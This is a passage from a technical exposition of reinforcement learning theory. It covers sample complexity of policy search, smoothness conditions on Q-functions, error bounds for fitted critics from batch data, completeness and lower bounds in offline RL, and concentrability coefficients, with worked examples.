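Their method needs a simulator that computes the next state from the current state, the action and some random numbers, which are fixed in advance. In the corridor, a scenario consists of the starting cell and ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the move at each step succeeds if that step's number is at most 0.9. The program draws m scenarios and runs every candidate policy on the same ones, so the estimated value is a deterministic function of the policy, which an ordinary optimiser can maximise. A scenario serves the same purpose as one of the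 trajectory trees from the first section but needs only ten random numbers. This saves storage and random draws, but the program still has to simulate each new policy it tries.

With two actions, PEGASUS needs only a limit on the policy class Π, because the number of scenarios sufficient for uniform convergence depends on the richness of Π and not on the complexity of the environment. Ng and Jordan proved that this fails with infinitely many actions, even for policies that always choose the same action. For example, suppose there is one action for each finite collection of intervals in [0, 1] whose lengths add up to one half, and the simulator returns a reward of 1 if its random number falls inside the chosen action's collection and −1 otherwise. Each action then has a true value of 0, since the two rewards are equally likely. But for any m random numbers, some action has intervals that contain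 them all, so its estimated value is 1.

The problem comes from this simulator, since another simulator of the same environment, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the number exceeds 0.5, doesn't have it. Ng and Jordan saw a mild version of the effect in a small grid world with 65,536 policies, where scrambling the random numbers before use led to slightly worse policies even though it left the environment's probabilities unchanged.

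Their positive result for infinite action sets therefore restricts the policy and the simulator together. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the map from one state to the next when the policy chooses the action and the random numbers are fixed. Suppose two policies would send the same state to next states at most η apart. After one step the gap between their trajectories is at most η. After two it is at most η + Kη, since the old gap stretches by K and a new one appears. After H steps it is at most

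η (1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1)).

For K = 1.1 and H = 100, the factor K^H is about 13,800, and the whole sum is about ten times that. The cover's radius must shrink accordingly to keep trajectories together. For a class with p parameters, the factor K^H adds ln 13,800, or 9.5, per parameter to the log covering number, and the sum adds another 2.3. With K = 2, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰ and adds 69 per parameter. So exponential growth along the trajectory causes only linear growth in the sample size, and the number of scenarios required by Ng and Jordan's theorem is correspondingly polynomial in the logarithm of the Lipschitz constant. For the neural actor above, the factor K^H alone adds about 0.7 million when K = 1.1 and about 5.0 million when K = 2, well above the critic's 1.33 million in the second case.

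These conditions are sufficient, and *PEGASUS* itself contains a case that works without them. In a bicycle simulator, the program learned two 15-weight controllers, one for the handlebars and one for the rider's balance, from only 30 scenarios of 500 steps. The goal was one kilometre away. In 500 test rides with ten learned policies, the longest route was about 1.07 km, against about 7 km for the earlier method. The reward in this task jumps when the bicycle falls over, so it isn't Lipschitz. (The program also rewarded progress towards the goal, which helps the optimiser and has nothing to do with the theorem.)

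*Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2006) assumes, instead of a Lipschitz condition, that computing an action, a transition and a reward each takes at most τ arithmetic operations or comparisons. This covers programs with jumps and branches. It also covers linear dynamics with unbounded actions, where no single Lipschitz constant holds for all policies. If d_θ is the number of policy parameters, the class of possible returns has pseudo-dimension at most 4d_θ(6τH + 3).

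The more general bound is much larger when the Lipschitz condition does hold. By the paper's count, a linear system with 17 state variables and six commands needs about 816 operations per transition. Over 100 steps, the general bound comes to nearly two million per parameter, while the Lipschitz route with K = 2 adds 69. Both bounds grow linearly in H, but the factors multiplying H differ.

Some condition of this sort is unavoidable. Bartlett and Tewari used discounted returns, which weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. In their first example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, the reward equals the state, and the policy can move to any state. Each policy has a finite set T of positive numbers. From a starting state in T, it moves to 0 and stays there. From any other positive state, it moves to a slightly negative number, and from any negative state, it moves to −1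 and stays there.

All these policies make almost the same first move, and their rules have Lipschitz constant 1 except for a single jump at 0. Their fat-shattering dimension, a coarser relative of the pseudo-dimension, is finite at any fixed scale. Yet two steps are enough to turn a negligible difference into a permanent one. If the starting states come from an unknown finite set much larger than the sample, the best policy uses that whole set as T, and a learner that has seen only a few of its members cannot guess the others. Bartlett and Tewari proved that, for any sample size and selection rule, some starting distribution leaves an expected loss of nearly γ²/(1 − γ), which is about 98 for γ = 0.99.

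The policy class in their second example has pseudo-dimension 1. Each policy's first step writes the starting state and a code for T into the binary digits of the next state, and its second step reads them back. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but it shows that no theorem can rely on the pseudo-dimension of the policy class alone.

### When the true Q-function is Lipschitz

A critic avoids composing policies explicitly, but Q is the expected sum of rewards along the trajectory, so the same growth affects its slope. A steep Q may lie outside a class of L-Lipschitz critics, in which case realizability fails.

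Take a fixed policy and a closed-loop constant K as above, and let the reward along the policy change by at most ℓ per unit change in the state. If two trajectories start a distance x apart and use the same random numbers, they are at most K^t x apart after t steps. The difference between the values of the two starting states is then at most

ℓx (1 + γK + γ²K² + …) = ℓx / (1 − γK), provided that γK < 1.

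The contraction condition is γK < 1, where K bounds how much the dynamics and the policy together can amplify small differences in the state per step. When it holds, Q is Lipschitz in the state and the action if the reward and a single transition are, because the chosen action enters only at the first step. With γ = 0.99, the condition requires K < 1.0101, so small differences may grow by at most about 1% per step.

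The value function can fail to be Lipschitz when γK > 1, even if the dynamics and reward are Lipschitz. In one example, the state is a number s between −1 and 1 that grows by 10% at every step until it reaches 1 or −1, where it stays. The reward is s and γ = 0.99. The dynamics have Lipschitz constant K = 1.1, so γK = 1.089. Starting from s = 0, the state never moves and the value is 0. Starting from s = 0.000001, the state reaches 1 after 145 steps. The discounted rewards from then on add up to 23.3 and the earlier ones to 2.6, so the value is about 26 out of a possible 100. For small positive s, the value is roughly proportional to s^0.105, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds near 0.

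With a finite horizon, the sum has finitely many terms, so a Lipschitz constant always exists. For K = 1.1, ℓ = 1 and no discounting, the constant is 15.9 over 10 steps and about 138,000 over 100 steps.

The condition can also hold when a crude check suggests that it fails. Suppose s′ = 1.1s + a and the policy is a = −0.6s. The combined map is s′ = 0.5s, so K = 0.5 and the value function has a Lipschitz constant of about 2, whereas adding the separate constants gives 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 as the bound on K. A good controller usually makes the loop stable, so the optimal Q may be much smoother than the Q-functions of earlier policies. An actor-critic algorithm has to evaluate those earlier policies too, including an untrained one that lets the state diverge, so its critic class must be rich enough to represent their Q-functions.

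Randomness in the environment offers a route that needs no contraction. Antos and colleagues assumed that the probability of the next state landing in any given set changes by at most L_P per unit change in the action, and that the reward changes by at most L_r. If values lie between 0 and Q_max, applying the Bellman operator to any critic, however jagged, gives a function whose Lipschitz constant in the action is at most

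L_r + γ Q_max L_P.

The bound depends on the size of the old critic but not its slope, so the slope doesn't compound over repeated updates. The same argument works for changes in the state if the transition probabilities also vary smoothly with the state. In the runaway example, suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added at each step before the state is cut off at ±1. Two next-state distributions whose centres are x apart then differ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set) by at most about 4x. Since values span a range of 200, the Lipschitz constant of the value function is at most about 870. Moving the start from 0 to 0.000001 therefore changes the value by less than 0.001, compared with 26 without the noise.

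Deterministic dynamics violate this assumption wherever the action affects the next state, because the distributions concentrated on two different next states don't overlap, however close the states are. Only the contraction argument remains available for a deterministic simulator.

### Smooth critics without a fixed number of parameters

Suppose we know only that Q is smooth, and take F to be every function with that degree of smoothness. The class is Hölder with smoothness α and size R if its functions and their derivatives up to order α are bounded by R, with the usual adjustment when α is a fraction. Let the state and action together have D coordinates, each between 0 and 1. Then ln N(ρ) grows as

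(R/ρ)^(D/α).

For α = 1, we can cut the cube of inputs into cells of side about ρ/R. A Lipschitz function varies by no more than about ρ within a cell, so one number per cell approximates it to within about ρ. There are about (R/ρ)^D cells, and each adds a roughly constant amount to the logarithm of the covering number, because a cell's value must be close to its neighbour's. For larger α, a polynomial in each cell approximates the function better than a constant. Its error is about R times the side to the power α, so the cells can have side about (ρ/R)^(1/α), and only about (R/ρ)^(D/α) of them are needed.

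With D = 23 and R/ρ = 10, the formula gives 10²³ for Lipschitz functions and 46 million for α = 3, before constants. Reducing ρ by a factor of ten multiplies the α = 3 figure by 46 million. For the fixed network with 72,193 parameters, the same reduction raises the bound from 1.28 million to 1.44 million. The network class is far smaller, but no theorem guarantees that it contains the Q-function of a given task, whereas the Hölder class does whenever the smoothness assumption holds.

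The growth of ln N(ρ) determines how fast the critic improves. The squared error of a regression is roughly ρ² from the covering plus ln N(ρ)/n from sampling noise. When ln N(ρ) grows like ρ^(−D/α), the two terms balance at ρ² = n^(−2α/(2α+D)). Huang and colleagues proved this rate for sigmoid neural critics, up to a factor of (ln n)³, when α exceeds 2. The number of nonzero parameters in their networks grows as n^(D/(2α+D)) ln n, so that the approximation error falls as fast as the statistical error. The exponent in the error rate is the best possible for regression under this smoothness assumption alone.

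For α = 3 and D = 23, the exponent is 6/29. Reducing the squared error tenfold therefore takes 10^(29/6), or about 68,000, times as much data, and somewhat more with the logarithmic factor. If every unspecified constant is 1, n^(−6/29)(ln n)³ falls back below 1 only at around 10²⁶ transitions. An actor that follows the critic's slope with respect to the action, as many continuous-control methods do, also needs that slope to be accurate. The slope's squared error falls only as n^(−2(α−1)/(2α+D)), so reducing it tenfold takes about 18 million times as much data.

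The result also relies on unusually good data. To collect one transition, the program starts from a uniformly random state and action, runs the current actor for a random number of steps and keeps only the last transition. This guarantees coverage of the whole space, but takes an average of 1/(1 − γ) simulated steps per recorded transition, or 100 at γ = 0.99. The Q-function of every policy must also be smooth. Huang and colleagues showed that this holds if the average reward and the transition density are Hölder in the state and action, even if the actor is not smooth. Much as in the Lipschitz bound above, the smoothness of the environment's noise makes Q smooth whatever the policy does afterwards.

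### Fewer dimensions, or more noise

The exponent D counts input coordinates, which can overstate how many directions the data vary in. Camera images from the corridor robot have thousands of pixels, but if the lighting is constant, they depend only on where the robot is and which way it faces. If the states an agent can reach lie on a smooth surface of dimension d_S inside a larger space, the number of cells needed to cover the surface depends on d_S, and the entropy exponent from the cell argument becomes (d_S + d_A)/α instead of D/α. For example, if the 17 sensor readings trace out a four-dimensional surface, then with six motor commands and α = 3, cutting squared error tenfold takes about 460 times as much data, instead of 68,000 times as much.

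The action coordinates usually still add to the dimension. If a deterministic actor collected all the data, the pairs (s, π(s)) would also lie on the four-dimensional surface, but they would give no evidence about other actions, so the actor would have no basis for improving. Exploration spreads the data over the action coordinates and brings the total back to ten. The surface must also contain the states that later policies reach. Sensor noise thickens the surface, so at radii below the noise level the critic class has the full dimension again unless the critic can ignore the noise.

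Noise in the dynamics also lowers the exponent. Qi (2026), in *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, studied continuous-time control in which random motion pushes the state in every direction. Applying the Bellman operator over a time step Δt to a critic that is Lipschitz in the state gives a function with smoothness 2 + κ in the state, where κ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the smoothness of the environment. The function is only Lipschitz in the action, because the noise doesn't act on the action. With κ = 0.5, cells can be wide in the 17 state directions but must stay narrow in the six action directions, so the entropy exponent is 17/2.5 + 6 = 12.8, compared with 23 for a class that is Lipschitz in both state and action.

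For an entropy exponent q, balancing covering error against random error as before gives a squared error of order n^(−2/(2+q)). The table lists this rate for each case, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Smoothness assumption | Entropy exponent q | Data for a tenfold cut in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz in all 23 coordinates | 23 | 3 trillion times |
| 2.5 derivatives in 17 state coordinates, Lipschitz in 6 actions | 12.8 | 25 million times |
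| 3 derivatives in all 23 coordinates | 7.7 | 68,000 times |
| 3 derivatives, states on a 4-dimensional surface, 6 actions | 3.3 | 460 times |

Noise helps less when the time step is short, because it has little time to act. In the bound that Qi proved, the size R of the smoothed class grows as Δt^(−(1+κ)/2). With κ = 0.5, controlling the system ten times as often raises R by a factor of 5.6. The state's share of the entropy scales as R^6.8, so it grows about 126,000-fold. The theorem also assumes that noise acts in every direction. Mechanical systems typically violate this assumption, because random forces disturb the velocities directly and the positions only through them.

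## Bounding the critic's error from a batch of data

The previous two sections bounded the sizes of the critic and actor classes. This section uses a log covering number to bound the critic's error after it learns from a fixed batch of n transitions. We assume for now that the transitions are drawn independently from one distribution over state-action pairs, and that all critics and regression targets lie between 0 and B.

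### One regression step

Take an old critic f and a policy π. Each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) supplies a target

y = r + f(s′, π),

where f(s′, π) is the average of f over the actions π takes in s′. The algorithm then picks the new critic ĝ in F with the lowest average of (g(s, a) − y)². Given s and a, the mean of y is Tf(s, a), where T is the Bellman operator for π, so the regression aims at the function Tf. Completeness guarantees that F contains it.

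To see how close ĝ comes, compare the loss of any candidate g with the loss of Tf on the same transition:

X_g = (g − y)² − (Tf − y)² = (g − Tf)(g + Tf − 2y).

The mean of X_g is the mean squared gap between g and Tf. Call this e(g), the squared Bellman error of the step. Since the second factor is never larger than 2B in size, the variance of X_g is at most 4B² e(g). Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's that uses the variance, then gives for a fixed g, with probability at least 1 − δ,

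e(g) − (average of X_g over the data) ≤ √(8B² e(g) ln(1/δ)/n) + 4B² ln(1/δ)/(3n).

A union bound over N possibilities replaces ln(1/δ) by ln(N/δ). The average of X_g cannot be positive for the chosen ĝ, because Tf is in the class and ĝ has the lowest loss. Dropping that term leaves an inequality with e(ĝ) on both sides, and solving it gives

e(ĝ) ≤ 10.5 B² ln(N/δ)/n.

Chen and Jiang proved a version of this for targets that use the best next action. Their constant is 56/3, about 18.7, because they allow Tf to lie slightly outside the class.

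The 1/n rate comes from the comparison with Tf. The targets contain noise that no critic can predict, which makes each measured loss fluctuate by an amount of order 1/√n. But the same noise enters the losses of g and Tf on each transition, so most of it cancels in the difference, and the closer g is to Tf, the more cancels. The plain union bound from the first section controls each loss separately, so it doesn't benefit from this cancellation. Since squared losses range up to B², it only gives e(ĝ) ≤ 2B² √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

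Suppose B = 10 and ln N = 150, the log covering number at radius 0.1 for the state values of the ten-feature linear pair. With n = 10,000 and constants dropped, the squared error is 100 × 150/10,000 = 1.5, so the root-mean-square error is about 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The table includes the constants, with δ = 0.05.

| Transitions | Root-mean-square error, constants dropped | With the constant 10.5 | Plain union bound |
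|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 100 million | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.42 |

At 10,000 transitions, the sharper argument barely improves on the plain bound. It helps more with more data, because a hundred times as many transitions reduces its error bound tenfold but reduces the plain bound only by a factor of about 3.2. These errors are averages over the data distribution, so the critic can still be far off at state-action pairs that rarely occur in the batch.

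### Why the cover includes the target

If the algorithm had fixed f and π before it saw the batch, N would only have to count the candidates for g. But f usually comes from an earlier regression on the same transitions, and the actor has changed in response to it, so the targets may already fit the noise in the batch. Suppose one state-action pair occurs ten times in the batch, each time with a different next state drawn from a continuum. If the old critic equals 10 at those ten states and 0 everywhere else, the true average next value is 0, but all ten targets are 10, so the new critic learns 10. The inequality therefore has to hold for every f and π that the algorithm could have used, as well as every g.

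The count N is then the product of the sizes of the covers for the new critic, the old critic and the policy, so ln N is of the order of ln(N_F N_Π). The figure of 150 already includes the old critic and the policy. Adding 53 for the new critic raises the error from 1.2 to 1.4, with constants dropped.

The radius must also be small. Moving g and the state values by 0.1 each can change X_g by as much as 8, more than the squared error of 1.5 we are trying to establish. A radius of 0.001 reduces this to 0.08. The log covering numbers at that radius are 99 for the new critic and 242 for the state values, 341 in total, and the error becomes 1.8. In general, a radius of order 1/n keeps the rounding error from worsening the 1/n rate, and for classes with a fixed number of parameters it increases the bound by only a logarithmic factor.

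An algorithm can avoid covering the target by collecting a fresh batch for each round. The old critic and the policy are then fixed before the new batch is collected, so only the 99 remains. But splitting the 10,000 transitions across ten rounds leaves 1,000 for each, and the error is then 3.1. Reusing the whole batch gives a smaller error here, even with the larger cover.

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, made the same comparison for an algorithm that learns state values with a simulator. Each round works as follows:

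1. Take N random states.
2. Simulate every action M times from each state, and average the reward plus the discounted old value of the next state.
3. Use the highest of these averages as the state's target, and fit a new value function to the targets.

When all rounds reuse the same samples, the proof covers the class of differences f − Tg for all f and g in the function class. For a fixed total budget, fresh samples multiply the data requirement by the number of rounds, while reuse multiplies it by the pseudo-dimension of this class. The best number of rounds is about 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, so reuse gives the better bound when the pseudo-dimension is below about 100. Simulations by Munos and Szepesvári were consistent with this.

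Their rate is slower than ordinary regression's because step 3 takes a maximum over noisy averages. If two actions each lead to a value of 0 or 1 with equal chance, the true maximum is 0.5, but the target averages 0.75 with one simulation per action and about 0.53 with 100. So M has to grow with N, and for squared loss the error falls only as n^(−1/6), compared with n^(−1/4) for plain regression under the same kind of proof. Munos and Szepesvári expected that learning action values would remove this slowdown. The maximum then applies to a known function at a recorded next state, and the regression does the averaging.

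### The double-sampling bias

Fitted iteration keeps the old critic fixed while it fits the new one. Searching directly for one critic that satisfies the Bellman equation, by minimising the average of (f(s, a) − r − f(s′, π))² with f in both places, uses a biased loss, and more data doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose the reward is 0 and the next state has value 0 or 1 with equal chance. The correct value of the current state is 0.5, which gives a Bellman error of 0. But the squared difference between 0.5 and the sampled next value is (0.5 − 0)² or (0.5 − 1)², so the measured loss is 0.25 on every transition. The extra 0.25 is the variance of the next value.

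The variance depends on f, so it distorts the choice of critic. Let the two next states be A, which pays a final reward of 1, and B, which pays 0. The correct critic has a loss of 0.25 on the first transition and 0 on the second. A critic that values A at 0.75 and B at 0.25 has a loss of 0.0625 on each, or 0.125 in total. Minimising the loss selects this wrong critic, because the variance is smaller when the critic gives the next states similar values.

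The bias is named after its textbook fix, which is to draw two independent next states for each state-action pair and multiply the two differences. In the example, the product averages to 0 for the correct value. A recorded batch rarely contains two next states for the same pair, so this generally requires a simulator. With deterministic transitions, the variance is zero and there is no bias.

In fitted iteration, the variance of the targets depends on the old critic f, so it adds the same amount to the loss of every candidate g and doesn't change which one has the lowest loss. Completeness then ensures that the candidate with the lowest loss can be close to Tf.

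Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, kept the direct search and subtracted the variance. Write L̂(g; f) for the average of (g(s, a) − r − f(s′, π))². Their critic minimises, over f in F,

L̂(f; f) − min over g in G of L̂(g; f).

The auxiliary function g is fit to the same targets as the critic, so both losses contain the same variance, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, the best g for the correct critic also has a loss of 0.25, which leaves 0. The subtraction leaves 0.0625 for the wrong critic, so the correct critic now has the lower value. For any fixed f, g and policy, the difference between the two losses is provably an unbiased estimate.

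With unlimited data the criterion equals

(mean squared gap between f and Tf) − (mean squared gap between Tf and the nearest g in G).

If G contains Tf for every f in F, a condition called completeness with an auxiliary class, the second term is zero. Otherwise the criterion can be small for a critic with a large Bellman error, because no g in G fits the Bellman targets much better than the critic does. In the extreme case where F and G contain the same single function, the criterion is 0 however wrong that function is.

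Chen and Jiang showed that with G = F, any critic at which fitted iteration settles also solves the minimax problem, and that fitted iteration never settles if the minimum is above zero. For linear critics, Antos and colleagues showed that the minimax solution is the same as that of least-squares temporal difference learning, an older method that solves a set of linear equations. The neural actor-critic of Huang and colleagues uses the same subtraction with sigmoid networks for both f and g. It collects a fresh block of transitions for each update, so the current actor is fixed before the block is collected and needs no cover.

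### Data from a single trajectory

Recorded transitions often come from one long run of an existing controller, so they depend on each other. The 2008 analysis by Antos and colleagues covers this case. It assumes that the controller tries every action with some minimum probability in every state, that the distribution of states stays constant over time, and that the dependence between two parts of the trajectory decays exponentially with the time between them (exponential β-mixing).

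Their proof cuts the trajectory into blocks and keeps every second one. If the discarded blocks are long enough, the remaining ones are almost independent, so concentration inequalities apply to them. Suppose the dependence after m steps is e^(−m/10). With blocks of 100 steps, the proof must add about 0.004 to its failure probability to account for the remaining dependence. But 10,000 transitions then contain only 50 usable blocks. The bound treats the data as 50 independent samples, so the effective sample size falls in proportion to the mixing time. If the dependence decays only as a power of m, they expect the error bound to shrink with the logarithm of the trajectory length, too slowly to be useful in practice.

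In this algorithm the policy takes the action with the highest value under the previous critic, so the class to cover contains critics evaluated at another critic's best action. With M actions and linear critics that have p features per action, the effective dimension in the bound is 3Mp + M(M − 1)p. With ten features per action, this is 80 for two actions and 480 for six. Reusing the trajectory for K rounds adds only a ln K term.

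The policy's error shrinks as N^(−1/4) in the trajectory length N. The same fourth root appears in Antos and colleagues' 2007 analysis, and they suspected that it was an artefact of the proof. Chen and Jiang later obtained n^(−1/2) for independent data and finite classes, using the variance argument above.

### What happens when completeness fails

Adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, as the first section explained, and fitted iteration may then fail however much data it has.

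Munos and Szepesvári point to counterexamples from the 1990s in which the class contains the optimal values, the algorithm computes every update exactly, and fitted iteration still diverges. A simple one has two states and no rewards. Both states lead to the second state, so the true values are 0. The critic has one weight w and assigns w to the first state and 2w to the second, which gives the right answer at w = 0. Both targets are 2γw, and the least-squares fit to them, with equal weight on the two states, is

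new w = 1.2 γw.

With γ = 0.99, w grows by 19% per round and is about 5,500 times its starting value after 50 rounds, even though the calculation has no sampling error. The class that contains only w = 0 is complete, but it becomes incomplete when every w is allowed and complete again when each state has its own weight.

Completeness rarely holds exactly, and a bound has to include the shortfall. Let ε_app be the mean squared gap between Tf and the nearest function in the class, for the worst f in the class. (Its root is the inherent Bellman error.) The lemma of Chen and Jiang implies

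e(ĝ) ≤ (56/3) B² ln(N/δ)/n + √(32B² ε_app ln(N/δ)/n) + ε_app.

The middle term is, up to a constant, the geometric mean of the other two, so it never dominates. The right-hand side is at most about 27 B² ln(N/δ)/n + 2ε_app. More data shrinks only the first of these two terms. If the class's best approximation to some Tf is off by 0.5 in root mean square, the bound on the error never falls below 0.5. Coverage and the horizon magnify this floor when the critic's error becomes policy error.

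In some environments, enlarging the class is certain to lower the floor. If the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state, the Bellman operator turns any bounded function into a Lipschitz one, as the previous section showed for noisy dynamics. The inherent Bellman error therefore goes to zero for a sequence of classes that approximates all Lipschitz functions ever more closely. Munos and Szepesvári used this to prove that fitted value iteration becomes optimal in the limit, provided the pseudo-dimension of the class grows more slowly than the number of samples.

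### A small class and good coverage are not enough

Completeness is an awkward assumption, but realizability and a small concentrability coefficient cannot replace it. Chen and Jiang conjectured this but could not prove it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) gave a proof. For any number of states S ≥ 9, it constructs a family of tasks with two actions, a class of two critics and a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. The class contains the Q-function of every policy, yet any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) samples loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return on some task in the family.

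In each task only the first action matters. Action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward. There are many intermediate states, and a hidden subset of them are "planted". Action 2 leads to a random planted state, and from there the agent moves to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to Y, which gives no reward. The unplanted intermediate states lead to Z or Y, and no policy reaches them. The tasks come in two types.

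| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The batch samples all intermediate states equally often and contains no transitions that start in Z, so it doesn't show the reward there. In both types, 1/8 of the transitions from intermediate states go to X, 1/2 to Y and 3/8 to Z. The two types are therefore indistinguishable as long as no intermediate state appears more than once in the batch. Transitions from the starting state reveal some planted states, but when S is large the batch almost never contains a transition out of one of those same states.

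The critics don't help distinguish planted from unplanted states, because the reward at Z makes them equally valuable. Completeness fails because applying the Bellman operator to the type 2 critic in a type 1 task does distinguish them, giving planted states a quarter of the maximum value and unplanted states three quarters (both discounted by one step). A complete class would therefore need a different function for each possible planted set. The number of such sets is exponential in S, so the log covering number would grow in proportion to S, and the regression inequality would give no guarantee without a correspondingly large batch.

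The difficulty comes from the extra data on states that no policy can reach. Without it, the share of transitions into X would directly reveal the type. Foster and colleagues also proved a version in which actual policies generate the data. In that version, the number of samples must grow either roughly as S^(1/3), or exponentially in the concentrability coefficient or in 1/(1 − γ).

In that second construction, the learner sees only the first two steps of each run. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with complete trajectories from a single data-collecting policy, and a concentrability coefficient that grows only polynomially with the horizon, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. This holds even for the easier task of estimating the value of one given policy. The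 paper also shows that the relevant coefficient is the one computed after merging all states that no critic in F distinguishes. In the planted construction, merging the intermediate states makes it look as if action 2 could lead to Z, and the batch contains no data about Z.

Several additional assumptions restore guarantees with a polynomial number of samples. The planted construction violates each of them.

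| Additional assumption | Why the construction violates it |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The class would need a function for every possible planted set |
| The data cover every possible next state in proportion to its probability, from any state and action | Unplanted states lead to Z, where the batch has no transitions |
| For evaluating a policy, a second class contains the ratio of the policy's visits to the data's | The ratio is zero outside the planted set, so this class would also need a function for every set |
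| Deterministic transitions | Intermediate states lead to random outcomes |
| A simulator that can restart from the data distribution, with a class that contains every policy's Q-function | The learner has only the batch |

In 2021, Xie and Jiang proved the result for the coverage of next states, with realizability as the only condition on the class. One can instead start from a class of environment models that contains the true one. Chen and Jiang noted that the optimal Q-functions of these models, together with their images under each model's Bellman operator, automatically satisfy completeness. The log size of the class of Q-functions is at most that of the model class, and the log size of the class of images is at most twice that. However, the planted construction has exponentially many models.

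### Linear optimal values

A simulator is not a general remedy either if we know only that the optimal Q-function is realizable. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, considered a planner that can query a simulator at any state and action and knows d features of each state-action pair, with Q* exactly linear in those features. The log covering number of such critics grows only linearly with d, yet any planner that reliably finds a good action needs a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and the horizon H.

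The construction gives each action a feature direction almost perpendicular to all the others, and high-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many such directions. The same hidden action is best in every state. Any other action leads deeper into a tree, and apart from the reward for the hidden action, the only rewards come at the last step, where they are random and extremely rare. The advantage of the hidden action grows by a constant factor with each step back from the end, so a gap of at least 1/4 at the start means an exponentially small gap at the last step. The planner must either find the hidden action by chance or detect a tiny average reward at the end. In the setting that gives the bound above, the number of actions is about e^((d − 1)/128), so the exponential dependence on d only becomes severe when there are thousands of features. With 2,000 features there are about six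 million actions.

Weisz and colleagues showed that fitting the values backwards by least squares finds a policy within δ of optimal with about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries. This is polynomial in d for any fixed horizon H, so the problem remains manageable when the horizon is short.

Stronger structure removes the exponential cost altogether, for example:

- The Q-functions of all policies are linear in the features.
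- The reward is linear in the features and the transition matrix has low rank, which implies the previous condition.
- Both transitions and rewards are deterministic. The hard construction is deterministic except for its rewards at the last step, so a little randomness makes an exponential difference.

Guarantees under the first condition can be sensitive to a small approximation error. If linear functions represent every policy's Q-function only to within ε_lin, a planner can find a policy with loss of order √d ε_lin using polynomially many queries, but reducing the loss to order ε_lin can take exponentially many.

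## Turning critic error into a guarantee for the policy

The regression inequality bounds the critic's average error over the recorded data. But the actor follows the critic's values, and its policy may visit states that are rare in the data. The possible loss of reward depends on where the critic's errors lie relative to the states that the policies visit.

### From Bellman error to lost reward

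Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π from the starting state s₁. For a critic f, let b_h(s, a) be its Bellman error for π at step h, which is f_h(s, a) minus the reward and the expected next-step value f_{h+1}(s′, π). If we follow π through an episode and add up these errors, the next-step value subtracted at each step cancels against the value at the following step. This leaves

f₁(s₁, π) − J(π) = E_π[b₁ + b₂ + … + b_H],

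where E_π is the average over episodes run under π. So the critic's error about a policy's return is the sum of the Bellman errors along that policy's own path.

In the corridor, suppose a critic's only Bellman error is the −0.39 from the first section, at step 8 in cell 4 for the action "right". The policy "always go right" reaches cell 4 at step 8 with probability 0.0026, so the error lowers its estimated return by 0.001. A policy that pushes against the left wall for four steps and then goes right is in cell 4 at step 8 with probability 0.73, so the same error lowers its estimated return by 0.28.

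Now let π̂ be the learned policy, π any policy we want to compare it with, and b the critic's Bellman error for π̂. The same cancellation gives

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Σ b_h] − E_π[Σ b_h] + E_π[Σ (f_h(s_h, π) − f_h(s_h, π̂))].

The last term, the actor's share of the loss, is the critic's value for the comparator's actions minus its value for the actor's. It is zero or negative if the actor always takes the action with the highest critic value, and methods that change the policy gradually make it small over many updates. If f is the exact Q-function of π̂, the Bellman errors are zero and only this term remains. This special case is the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002.

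The Bellman errors in the identity are averages over the paths of π and π̂, whereas the regression controls them on the data distribution μ. The concentrability coefficient C, the largest ratio of a policy's visits to the data's, connects the two:

E_π|b_h| ≤ √(E_π[b_h²]) ≤ √(C E_μ[b_h²]).

If the root-mean-square error on the data is at most e at every step, the two Bellman terms add up to at most 2H√C e. With H = 10, e = 0.1 and the random robot's C = 32, this is 11.3, which is more than the largest possible return. Combining this bound with the regression inequality gives a sample size proportional to C H² B² ln N/ε². Doubling C therefore increases the data required as much as doubling the log covering number does. C depends on the environment and on how the data were collected, so it can't be calculated from covering numbers.

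### Data that cover every policy or only one

The identity contains the paths of both π and π̂. We can choose the comparator π, but we don't know π̂ before the algorithm runs, so the simplest theorems require the data to cover every policy it might return, an assumption called all-policy concentrability. If the policy "always go right" collected the corridor data, its own coefficient is 1, but the all-policy coefficient is infinite because the data contain no left moves. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in safety-critical tasks this assumption would require recordings of every dangerous state and action.

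Pessimism removes the requirement that the data cover the learned policy π̂. The term E_π̂[Σ b_h] is the amount by which the critic overestimates the value of π̂. If the critic never overestimates this value, the term is at most zero and we can drop it. The data then only have to cover the comparator, a condition called single-policy concentrability.

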